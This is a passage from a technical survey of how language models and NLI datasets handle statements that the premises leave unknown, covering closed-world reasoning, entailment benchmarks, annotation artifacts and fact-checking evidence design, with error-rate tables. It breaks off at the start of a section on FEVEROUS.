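# Answering "false" when the evidence leaves a statement unknown: language models on three-way reasoning tasks

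## Three-way tasks and the two ways to read silence

A three-way reasoning task gives a language model a short set of premises and a statement, and asks whether the premises make the statement true, make it false, or leave it open. Different datasets call the third answer Unknown, Neutral, Uncertain or Not Enough Info. The model must answer from the premises alone, regardless of what it learned about the subject in training.

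A model can make two opposite errors on these tasks. It can answer False when the premises don't settle the statement, as if leaving a fact out were the same as denying it. Or it can answer Unknown when a few steps of reasoning from the premises would settle the statement. Experiments have found both errors, in proportions that vary widely across models and datasets. Comparing them requires exact definitions of the labels and of the rules under which a missing fact counts as false.

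### The three labels

The premises "Anne is kind" and "Kind people are young" imply "Anne is young," so that statement is labeled True. "Anne is not young" is labeled False because the premises contradict it. "Anne is tall" is labeled Unknown because the premises imply nothing about height.

The general definition rests on entailment. A set of premises S entails a statement H, written S ⊨ H, if H holds in every situation in which all the premises hold. With ¬H for the negation of H, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, define the labels as follows:

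- True: S ⊨ H
- False: S ⊨ ¬H
- Unknown: neither S ⊨ H nor S ⊨ ¬H

Answering False therefore requires an argument from the premises to ¬H, just as answering True requires one from the premises to H. A failed search for an argument for H does not meet that requirement.

The definition assumes that the premises do not contradict one another. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement and its negation, so True and False would both apply. Three-way tasks leave out this fourth case, but *Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that includes it as Both, following the logician Nuel Belnap's scheme of four truth values.

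When the premises are consistent, the label of a statement determines the label of its negation. If H is True, ¬H is False; if H is False, ¬H is True; and if H is Unknown, ¬H is also Unknown. Huang and colleagues call this the negation map. Language models break this seemingly simple rule when the two statements appear in separate prompts.

### Closed, open and partly closed records

Whether a missing fact should count as false depends on the record it is missing from. A flight timetable lists every departure, so a traveller who finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse can conclude that there is none. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) illustrates this way of answering questions with an airline's data base and names it the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, a positive fact counts as false if it cannot be proved. A positive fact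 is a claim about named things with no "not" in it, such as "Anne is tall".

Reiter also gives the example of a small school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, whose data base records that a and b teach the student B. If we ask who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the data base contains no statement that c or d does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d, as anyone consulting the school's records would expect. The convention also keeps data bases much smaller. An airline, for example, does not have to list the pairs of cities it does not connect, which far outnumber the pairs it does.

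The closed-world rule is reliable only if the record is complete. In *On Reasoning by Default*, a survey from 1978, Reiter supposes that nobody knows whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago. The schedule then has no entry for the route, so anyone applying the rule would conclude that there is no such flight, and would be right only by luck.

A computer can apply the rule by trying to prove a statement and concluding that it is false if every possible proof fails. Keith Clark described a question-answering procedure that does this in *Negation as Failure* (1978). He showed that its negative conclusions follow from a "completed" version of the database, in which a fact holds only under the conditions given for it. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section, explains that completion changes "if" to "if and only if" and makes a fact false if no rule or entry supports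 it. For Anne's premises, completion means that people are young if and only if they are kind, that Anne is the only kind person, and that nobody is tall. The programming language Prolog uses negation as failure and prints "false" when it cannot prove a goal. The lecture notes *Negation as Failure*, which share Clark's title, advise students to read this as "no, I cannot prove it".

A closed-world system may have to withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. If someone adds "Anne is tall" to the premises, for example, the system has to withdraw its earlier False. A system that relies only on entailment never has to withdraw a True or a False when someone adds premises. As long as the premises stay consistent, the only answer that can change is Unknown, which may become True or False.

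The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose the only premise is "Anne is tall or Bob is tall". Neither "Anne is tall" nor "Bob is tall" can be proved, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the premise. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements that each assert at most one positive fact, either outright or on conditions. Anne's two premises are Horn clauses, but many statements in ordinary English are not, and for those there may be no coherent closed-world answer.

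A medical note, unlike a timetable, should be read under the open-world assumption, which treats a fact as unknown if the record neither establishes nor contradicts it. A doctor who treats a sprained ankle may write nothing about penicillin, perhaps because they never asked, and the patient may still be allergic to it. A pharmacist who read the note like a timetable would conclude that there is no allergy, which could be dangerous. Only an explicit entry such as "no allergy to penicillin" would justify answering False to "The patient is allergic to penicillin."

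Most real records lie in between. The same note may contain a complete list of the patient's current medicines. If warfarin is not on the list, the patient is not taking it, but the allergy is still unknown. This is the local closed-world assumption, which *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes as an open world in general with a closed world for some kinds of fact. Golden, Etzioni and Weld built it into a planning program that carried out tasks on a computer (*Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, 1994). When the program is asked about a fact, it first looks in its store of facts and returns the value if there is one. Otherwise, it checks a separate store of completeness statements, for instance that it has seen every file in a certain directory. If such a statement covers the fact, the answer is False, and if none does, the answer is Unknown. Golden and colleagues also give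 the example of a program that has asked Alaska Airlines for fares and found none under $80. It can rule out such a fare on Alaska, provided it knows that the airline gives full information on its own flights, but it cannot rule one out on other airlines. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests language models under all three assumptions, changing only the rule for missing facts.

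A three-way task is an open-world task by definition. A model that calls a statement false because the premises don't establish it is applying a convention that is reasonable for reading a timetable but wrong for this kind of task.

### Two questions about Anne

It is tempting to conclude that any model which answers False to "Anne is tall" has adopted the closed-world assumption. One question cannot show this. Asking about the negation as well separates two quite different habits:

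| Treatment of a missing fact | "Anne is tall" | "Anne is not tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world rule | Unknown | Unknown |
| Strict closed-world rule | False | True |
| Rejection of anything unsupported | False | False |

The closed-world rule treats a positive fact as false when it cannot be proved. If the evidence doesn't settle whether Anne is tall, the rule makes "Anne is tall" false and "Anne is not tall" true. A model that rejects any unsupported statement answers False to both, which is incoherent because a statement and its negation cannot both be false. The two habits give the same answer to "Anne is tall", but only the closed-world answers respect the negation map.

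Dataset builders have long relied on the closed-world pair. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) wrote true-or-false questions under the closed-world assumption. They labeled half of the facts that the premises did not prove False, then negated the other half and labeled those True. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) follows the same pattern in its closed-world version, but its open-world version labels both unproved facts and their negations Unknown.

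A model might also answer True to "Anne is tall" and False to "Anne is not tall". This would be odd, but *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that the word "not" alone pulled BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, towards the negative label. Among the simplest statements containing "not", the correct label was Contradiction for 48.8%, but RoBERTa gave it to 64.6%. Statements without "not" received too many positive labels. A True followed by a False satisfies the negation map, so a consistent pair of answers does not by itself show that the model has understood the premises.

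One pair of answers is weak evidence. There are nine possible pairs, and a model that picked labels at random would produce each about once in nine tries. A model that answered False 70% of the time, regardless of the question, would give the double False on 49% of pairs. It therefore helps to add statements that the premises do settle. On "Anne is young", a strict closed-world reasoner and a model that rejects only unsupported statements will both answer True, because the premises support it. A model that is merely biased toward answering False will often get it wrong.

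### Counting the errors

Experiments usually report their results as a table with three rows and three columns. The rows are the gold labels, meaning the answers that the dataset counts as correct, and the columns are the model's answers. Write n(U→F) for the number of items whose gold label is Unknown and on which the model answered False, and likewise for the other cells. Write N(U), N(T) and N(F) for the total number of items with each gold label. The measures are then:

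- Unknown-to-false rate: n(U→F) / N(U)
- Unknown-to-true rate: n(U→T) / N(U)
- Recall on Unknown: n(U→U) / N(U)
- False share of missed Unknowns: n(U→F) / [n(U→F) + n(U→T)]
- Rate of over-answering Unknown: [n(T→U) + n(F→U)] / [N(T) + N(F)]

If the model always gives one of the three labels, the unknown-to-false rate, the unknown-to-true rate and recall on Unknown add up to 100%. The over-answering rate has a different denominator because it covers only the items that the premises settle.

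Accuracy, the share of all items that a model gets right, can conceal everything of interest here. Imagine two models, A and B, and a test of 300 items with 100 for each gold label. The cells give the number of True, False and Unknown answers, in that order:

| Gold label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 85 / 10 / 5 | 58 / 2 / 40 |
| False | 5 / 90 / 5 | 3 / 57 / 40 |
| Unknown | 10 / 55 / 35 | 3 / 2 / 95 |

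Each model gets 210 items right, an accuracy of 70%. Model A has an unknown-to-false rate of 55% and over-answers Unknown on only 5% of the settled items. For Model B, these rates are 2% and 40%. Improving Model A would require teaching it to answer Unknown more often, but the same training would make Model B worse.

Model A's unknown-to-false rate of 55% does not by itself establish that the model reads missing facts as false. Random guessing among the three labels would give a rate of about 33%. A hypothetical Model C could also give the same answers as Model A except on the gold-True items, where it answers True 35 times, False 55 times and Unknown 10 times. Its unknown-to-false rate is also 55%, but it answers False just as often when the premises prove the statement, so missing support does not explain its False answers. Model A answers False to only 10% of the proven statements, and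 the gap between 55% and 10% suggests that it treats missing facts specially.

Model C is invented, but real models also show a bias towards negative answers. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions when they lack the knowledge to answer. Providing relevant context or the option of answering "I don't know" generally reduced this tendency, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to strengthen it. Those questions tested what models remember and had only two permitted answers, so the result does not carry over directly to a task with premises and an Unknown label. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with whatever a questioner proposes, and found instead that models lean towards answering "no" regardless of what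 "no" means in the question. Such a bias will produce unknown-to-false errors even in a model that follows no rule about missing facts.

The False share of missed Unknowns depends on how many of the statements contain a "not". Suppose half of the gold-Unknown statements are negated. A strict closed-world reasoner will answer False to all the plain ones and True to all the negated ones, for a False share of 50%, the same as a coin toss between True and False. A model that rejects everything unsupported has a False share of 100%. On such a test, a very high False share is therefore evidence against the strict closed-world rule. Counting plain and negated statements separately distinguishes all three patterns. But if nearly all the Unknown statements are plain, the counts cannot distinguish the closed-world rule from rejecting everything unsupported.

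Mistakes in the gold labels also affect all these rates. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) lists six ProofWriter items that are labeled Unknown even though the premises prove or refute the statement. In one of them, assuming that the bald eagle is young leads to a contradiction, so the correct answer is False, but a model that gave this answer would be marked as making an unknown-to-false error. Six items are too few to noticeably change an average over thousands, though they could matter where a strong model makes only a few errors.

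Huang and colleagues report enough figures to calculate all the measures for two models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the models on the 204 validation items of FOLIO, a collection of short stories with conclusions to judge. The models saw the stories in logical notation and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Of the 69 gold-Unknown items, GPT-5.2 called 5 false and 3 true, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called 4 false and 9 true. The unknown-to-false rates are about 7% and 6%. The False shares are 63% and 31%, but they rest on only 8 and 13 errors, so the order could easily reverse in another sample. The models over-answered Unknown far more often, on 41.5% of the settled items for GPT-5.2 and 72.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the prompt told them to keep Unknown for cases that the premises really leave open. Huang and colleagues caution that a freer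 prompt, or one with explicit reasoning, could change these figures.

They then tried to recover the lost answers by asking about each statement and its negation, reconciling the two replies through the negation map, and asking more questions where doubt remained. Over-answering fell to 36.3% for GPT-5.2, with no increase in wrong answers on the gold-Unknown items. It fell by much more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 53.3%, but the model called 21 gold-Unknown items true or false, up from 13.

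## Textual entailment and the line between neutral and contradiction

The third answer, "unknown", came into language processing as a change to an older two-way task. In the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a system read a short text and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, and answered YES if the text entailed the hypothesis and NO if it didn't. A NO could mean that the text ruled out the hypothesis or only that it gave no support for it. In 2007, an optional pilot at the third challenge, RTE-3, split this answer into NO and UNKNOWN. The organizers explained on a page hosted by Stanford's natural language processing group that systems should distinguish a hypothesis the text shows to be false from one it leaves unknown. RTE-4 adopted the three-way format.

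### The RTE-3 pilot

Eight organizations submitted twelve sets of answers to the same 800 pairs. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, added up all 9,600 answers:

| Gold label | Answered YES | Answered UNKNOWN | Answered NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 2,449 | 2,172 | 299 |
| UNKNOWN | 929 | 2,345 | 542 |
| NO | 348 | 415 | 101 |

When the correct answer was Unknown, the systems answered false 14% of the time and true 24% of the time. They also answered Unknown on 45% of the settled pairs, partly because some used it as their default answer. GPT-5.2 erred in the same direction on FOLIO, though the two tests are too different for a close comparison.

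The 2007 systems were poor at recognizing contradictions, despite their low unknown-to-false rate. They answered NO to 12% of the real contradictions and 14% of the unknown pairs. Of their 942 NO answers, 101 (11%) were correct, compared with about 9% if the same number of NOs had been assigned at random. One system never answered NO. These failures had little effect on overall accuracy because only 72 of the 800 pairs were contradictions.

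People also found it hard to tell NO from UNKNOWN. Two assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology labeled every pair independently and agreed on 83% of them. At least one assessor answered NO on 120 pairs. The other agreed on 66 of these, but answered UNKNOWN on 43 and YES on 11. Some disagreements were about background knowledge, such as whether Hollywood is the same place as Los Angeles. Voorhees suggested that UNKNOWN might be a reasonable gold label wherever annotators disagree, since the disagreement is strong evidence that the text doesn't settle the question. This would raise the number of UNKNOWN pairs from 318 to 376 and reward systems that answer UNKNOWN by default.

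The standard for contradiction was deliberately loose. A pair counted as contradictory if a human reader would most likely conclude that the text and the hypothesis could not both be true. *Finding contradictions in text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) used a similar definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. Both definitions are weaker than the logical one, which requires the premises to entail the negation of the hypothesis. For example, "Ann sold a car to Ben" does not logically settle whether "Ben sold a car to Ann" is true, because each may have sold a car to the other. Most readers, however, would probably take the two sentences as conflicting accounts of one sale, so the pair would count as a contradiction under the loose standard.

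### Sentences about the same scene

The car example depends on whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had to settle this question before building the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* gives the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". These sentences contradict each other if they are about the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two.

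Neither choice works well as a general rule. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost the only contradictions left are between sweeping universal claims. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch.

Bowman and colleagues treated each pair of sentences as describing the same scene, and used photo captions to make that assumption natural. Each crowd worker saw a caption, but not the photo, and wrote three more captions for the same photo: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false caption, because the dogs can't be running and sitting at the same time.

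One pair from the finished corpus shows how much work this assumption does. The premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". As a matter of logic, the premise leaves the hypothesis open. There are many roads in the world, and a race somewhere doesn't stop a man from driving down an empty one. But all five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. If both sentences describe one photo, the road can't be lonely, because there is a crowd beside it. Writing P for the premise, H for the hypothesis and C for the assumption of a common scene, together with ordinary knowledge about crowds and roads, the difference is:

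- P alone does not entail ¬H, so the logical label is Unknown.
- P and C together entail ¬H, so the SNLI label is contradiction.

SNLI does not follow the closed-world assumption. Its instructions gave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a caption that might be true of a photo of two dogs. The original caption doesn't mention a stick, so the new one would be false under the closed-world assumption, but SNLI labels it neutral. Training on SNLI therefore teaches a model to label a statement a contradiction when its details conflict with the original caption, and neutral when the caption just doesn't mention them.

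A model used to captions could carry the habit of assuming that two sentences describe the same scene into a logic task, and so answer False when the correct answer is Unknown. Suppose the premise is "A man is in the garden" and the statement is "A man is in the kitchen". The gold label is Unknown because there may be two men, but the model might assume there is only one and answer False. Reminding it that missing facts are unknown might not correct this mistake, because the mistake is about who the sentences refer to.

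The later Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of writing and speech, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. A photo would make little sense for these texts. In the non-fiction version of the task, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) told workers that each line described "a situation or event" and asked for sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect about it. The premise and hypothesis are therefore still about the same event, but what that event includes is less clear than what a photo shows. For example, one pair has the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The gold label is contradiction, but one annotator chose neutral, presumably because it is unclear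 what "later" is later than.

Both sets of instructions also let workers use what they know about the world, which a strict three-way task does not allow. Both asked for a neutral sentence that might be true, which favors plausible additions over arbitrary ones. A logic dataset, by contrast, can pair "Anne is kind" with a statement that she has some unrelated property and label that statement Unknown. High accuracy on SNLI's neutral pairs is therefore limited evidence of how a model will treat such a statement.

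### Words that give the label away

A crowd worker who has to write a false sentence quickly can add "not" to a true one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed how strongly such habits affect the data. They trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

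Gururangan and colleagues found the clues by measuring how much more often each word occurred with a label than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Neutral sentences tended to give a purpose or a cause, as in the caption about catching a stick, and to add details with words such as "tall" and "sad". No single word was very common, so the classifier must have relied on many weak clues.

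Models that saw the premises also benefited from these clues. The best of three retrained systems scored 93.4% on the SNLI test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy pairs can create new false clues. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, for example, the word will then occur mostly in neutral and entailed sentences.

The way pairs are written seems to affect how closely negation is tied to contradiction. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by lay people and another by experts. It reports that the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations in the lay set, while only one of the top three was in the expert set. The negation datasets in Stanford NLP's *Stanford Contradiction Corpora* instead add a negation to every pair, using older RTE pairs that were originally half entailments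 and half non-entailments. Half of the resulting pairs are contradictions and half are unknown, so the presence of a negation no longer predicts either label.

A model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction will make unknown-to-false errors, but on different statements from a closed-world reasoner. If the premises leave Anne's height open, the model is more likely to label "Anne is not tall" False, while a strict closed-world reasoner would label it True. A test whose Unknown statements are mostly negated could therefore show many unknown-to-false errors in a model that doesn't make the closed-world assumption.

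Li and colleagues, who found this pull in RoBERTa, also worked out why it harms the neutral label in particular. In their account, a "not" gives False an undeserved bonus and the absence of "not" gives one to True. Unknown never receives a bonus. They tried to cancel the effect by scoring each statement x together with its negation ¬x:

score(y) = P(y | x) + P(ȳ | ¬x)

Here ȳ is the label that the negation map gives ¬x when x has the label y. Only one of the two sentences contains a "not", so True and False each get their bonus once. But Unknown still gets none, and a model could still choose it too rarely even when True and False are evenly balanced. Li and colleagues therefore add a further correction to the Unknown score, estimated from how much the model's answers to a statement and its negation disagree.

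### What a hundred annotators say

Even without such clues, some neutral labels are doubtful. In SNLI's checks, five people labeled each pair, and they agreed least on neutral. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so their dataset, ChaosNLI, represents the difficult cases. The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The number of pairs with each majority label changed as follows:

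| Majority label | SNLI, old | SNLI, new | MNLI, old | MNLI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 486 | 421 | 513 | 741 |
| Neutral | 677 | 813 | 721 | 583 |
| Contradiction | 351 | 280 | 365 | 275 |

With a larger crowd of annotators, the number of contradictions fell by 20% in SNLI and 25% in MNLI, whereas one might expect it to rise if people tended to read missing information as a denial. These are net changes, so some neutral pairs may still have become contradictions. But the large shift in MNLI was towards entailment, as if readers were filling gaps with what was probably true. For example, one premise describes a man cocking a pair of pistols. The original gold label for the statement that he was preparing to fire them was neutral, but 94 of 100 annotators accepted it.

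On other pairs, annotators split almost evenly between neutral and contradiction. In one, some men in a bar notice a tall blonde woman with "a fabulous face and figure", and the hypothesis is that they didn't appreciate her figure. Of the 100 annotators, 56 chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral. The premise describes her looks but not what the men thought of them, so neutral is correct under the logical definition. A model that answers neutral is still wrong according to the majority label.

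Nie and colleagues then tested BERT, RoBERTa and other models from 2018 to 2020. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Many of the remaining errors on these datasets were therefore on pairs that people also disagreed about. When a stronger model makes only a few unknown-to-false errors on SNLI or MNLI, those pairs are worth reading before concluding anything about how the model treats missing facts.

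### Contracts that leave something out

Contracts offer a more definite test, because a lawyer needs to know whether a clause is there. In *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) labeled 607 non-disclosure agreements against the same 17 hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the party receiving confidential information shall not reverse engineer objects that embody it. If the agreement has no term bearing on this, the label is NotMentioned. Annotators could label a hypothesis as entailed or contradicted only if they also marked the sentences or list items that supported the label.

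Models of the time did poorly on contradictions. A version of BERT adapted to the task reached an accuracy of 87.5%, against 67.4% for always choosing the most common label for each hypothesis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, was 0.83 for entailment but only 0.36 for contradiction. Koreeda and Manning attribute the gap to the small number of contradictions in the data. They published no counts of which labels the model confused, so it may have labeled real contradictions NotMentioned or labeled missing terms contradictions.

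A second experiment suggests that part of the difficulty was finding the evidence. Koreeda and Manning took only the entailed and contradicted pairs and asked models to choose between those two labels. Giving the smaller BERT model the correct passages, instead of letting it search the contract, raised its F1 for contradiction from 0.49 to 0.66.

Exceptions also lowered accuracy. A clause may forbid disclosure to anyone "except its employees", which reverses the answer to whether employees may see the information. On the affected hypotheses, accuracy for the rarer of the two labels was 77% without such an exception and 40% with one in the same passage. When the exception was elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away, the model got none of the cases with the rarer label right, though there were few of them. A model that overlooks an exception can cite a real clause for a wrong False,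 so asking for evidence doesn't prevent every such error.

The fixed list of hypotheses also limits what we can conclude from the scores. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, the larger BERT model's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. A model trained on hundreds of these agreements can learn what to look for with each of the 17 hypotheses. This is useful for reviewing contracts, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model can judge an unfamiliar statement.

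### When a missing fact is evidence

Outside these tests, people often treat missing information as a reason to say no, and they can be right. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) describes an interview with a man who was certain he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He had no memory that directly ruled it out, but he reasoned that nobody would forget such a thing, so he would know if it had happened. Textbooks often list arguments from ignorance like this one among the fallacies, but here the reasoning seems sound.

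Gentner and Collins tested when people find the inference convincing. Fourteen students read short scenarios and rated how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students judged whether she had seen a robin and forgotten it. Across all scenarios, the average rating was 1.26 when the students knew nothing about the person's memory and −0.78 when they learned that the person didn't remember the event.

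The effect was stronger when the person was an expert in the subject and when the event was more important. The average rating was −1.46 for experts and −0.10, which is close to undecided, for novices. The rating fell by 3.36 points for memorable events, such as seeing a robin, but by only 0.71 for less memorable ones, such as seeing a wren.

A second experiment, with fourteen other students, tested whether remembering many similar things has the same effect as being an expert. It did not, since the inference was weaker when the person remembered five related items than when they remembered two. Gentner and Collins suggest that the longer list may have drawn attention to how likely one more item was, and away from what the person would have remembered. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a long list is complete.

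A little probability shows why the two conditions matter. Let m be the chance that a source would report a fact if it were true, and d the chance that the source would report its negation if it were false. Assume that the source never reports anything untrue. If it reports neither, Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the fact is true, after the silence = odds before × (1 − m) / (1 − d)

Suppose a source would mention a fact 90% of the time if it were true (m = 0.9) and would never deny it if it were false (d = 0). If the odds that the fact is true start out even, the source's silence lowers them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The source's expertise and the fact's importance both raise m. If m is 1, silence means the fact must be false, which is the closed-world assumption. But if the source would deny a false claim as readily as it would report a true one, m equals d and silence is not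 evidence either way. Gentner and Collins note that people assume negative facts are less likely to be in memory than positive ones, which would make m larger than d and justify leaning towards no.

A typical three-way task breaks these conditions. The premises about Anne come from a puzzle's author, who deliberately left some statements open, not from an expert who would surely have mentioned her height. If the author is as willing to write "Anne is not tall" as "Anne is tall", the absence of both sentences doesn't favor either one.

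Under the logical definition, the gold label stays Unknown even when a statement's absence from the premises is strong evidence against it. If an unmentioned statement has only a 9% chance of being true, False may be the best guess about the world, but the premises still don't entail that the statement is false. The label is less clear under the looser standard of the RTE challenges. If a long obituary of a politician never mentions a presidency, it is extremely unlikely that the politician was ever president, and an annotator could defend either label. In a strict three-way task, False is correct for an unmentioned statement only if the premises also establish that their list of facts is complete.

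## FEVER and later fact-checking datasets

Fact-checking datasets use the same three-way classification, but a system must first find the evidence. The best known is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018. Annotators wrote about 185,000 claims based on Wikipedia articles and labeled each one Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Info. A system must search Wikipedia for relevant sentences, then choose a label.

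FEVER requires explicit evidence for both Supported and Refuted claims, and the annotators recorded the sentences that settle each one, usually one or two. Not Enough Info means that the annotators found nothing in Wikipedia to settle the claim either way. No particular sentence shows this, so FEVER has no annotated evidence for the 26% of its claims in this class.

A model that judges a claim from given passages needs passages for the Unknown claims too, in both training and testing, so someone has to supply them. The meaning of the label also changes, because FEVER's annotators judged claims against the whole of Wikipedia, while a model judges them against a few passages. A claim that Wikipedia supports is therefore Unknown if the supporting passage is not among those the model is given.

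### One claim, three kinds of missing evidence

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) invent the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". Three facts together support it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. There are several ways to turn this example into an Unknown item.

The easiest method is to attach a random passage to the claim. A model can then get the answer right by detecting that the passage and the claim have no words in common, without identifying what evidence would settle the claim.

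Near-misses, which relate to the claim but leave it open, are harder. "Acme opened its first factory in France" shares two names with the claim, so a model that relies on overlapping words will answer Supported. "The founder of Acme grew up in Canada" also leaves the claim open, but it pushes a model towards Refuted. The dataset builder's choice of near-misses therefore partly determines whether they produce unknown-to-true or unknown-to-false errors.

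Partial evidence gives the first two facts, both relevant, but omits the third, so the model has to detect that Alder's location is missing. If the town were Lyon instead, most models and most people would supply the missing fact from memory, but under the strict definition the answer would still be Unknown.

### What models learn from manufactured evidence

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how much this choice matters. They worked mainly with SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by experts and checked against the abstracts of research papers. They made five versions that differed only in the evidence attached to the Unknown claims, all with the same test mix of 76 Supported, 40 Refuted and 61 Unknown items.

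One version used a fixed placeholder meaning "no evidence", and another used random passages. The near-miss version used passages that a search engine ranked highly because they shared words with the claim. A "cited" version used text from papers cited for the claim but left out the sentences that settle it. The last version used unhelpful sentences from predictable positions in a document.

Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on each version and tested it on all of them. These are its F1 scores for Unknown on four of the five:

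| Trained on | Placeholder | Random | Near-miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The model trained on placeholders got every placeholder example right but never answered Unknown on near-misses, because it had learned to recognize the placeholder. Two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, did exactly the same.

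Some near-misses settle the claim by accident. Two annotators checked 250 near-miss and cited items and found that 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it. A dataset builder who skips this check will mark some correct answers of "supported" or "refuted" as errors.

Qiu and colleagues kept 54 of the confirmed items for a final test, on which every correct answer is Unknown:

| Trained on | Answered Unknown | Answered Supported | Answered Refuted |
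|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Position | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| Random | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Near-miss | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Cited | 68% | 7% | 25% |

After training on easy evidence, the typical error was to answer "true" when the evidence left a statement unknown. Training on harder evidence removed most of these errors, but "false" answers to unknown statements became slightly more common. The small differences mean little with only 54 items, but nothing here suggests that models answer "false" by default.

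The 87-to-13 split is also less firm than it looks. On average, the placeholder-trained model gave Unknown a probability of only 1%, but its probabilities for Supported and Refuted were close, at 54% and 45%. SciBERT, trained the same way, split its errors 57 to 43.

Another test used 114 Unknown items whose evidence came from the same paper as the decisive sentences. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa answered Unknown on 90% of them. These passages averaged about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 217 in the near-miss and cited items, so the model may have learned that short evidence means Unknown. SciBERT answered Unknown on none of the 114 items after placeholder training and on all of them after training on position-based evidence. But after the position-based training, it also answered wrongly on more than 99% of the same claims when it saw the decisive sentences, so its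 perfect recall on Unknown doesn't show that it was judging the evidence.

Larger models have this problem too. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, recognized 96% of the 54 hard items, partly because it answered Unknown too often, on 45% of test items when that was correct for only 34%. Fine-tuning on placeholders cut its recall on the hard items to 1%. Fine-tuning on all five kinds of evidence instead resulted in 86% recall, and the model then gave each of the three labels about as often as it was correct.

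Qiu and colleagues also tested partial evidence by removing one necessary fact from each item they used from HoVer, a dataset whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles. A model trained on placeholders again never answered Unknown, and it labeled 43% of the items Supported. If that percentage covers only the Unknown items, as it does elsewhere in the study, the other 57% were unknown-to-false errors, the reverse of the pattern on SciFact. However, nobody checked by hand whether the shortened evidence left these claims undecided.

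### Would the claim mislead you?

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor to FEVER, contains 87,026 claims to be checked against Wikipedia's text and tables. It avoids manufactured evidence by having annotators mark the most relevant passages even when these don't settle the claim. But it also changes the rule for labeling a claim Refuted.

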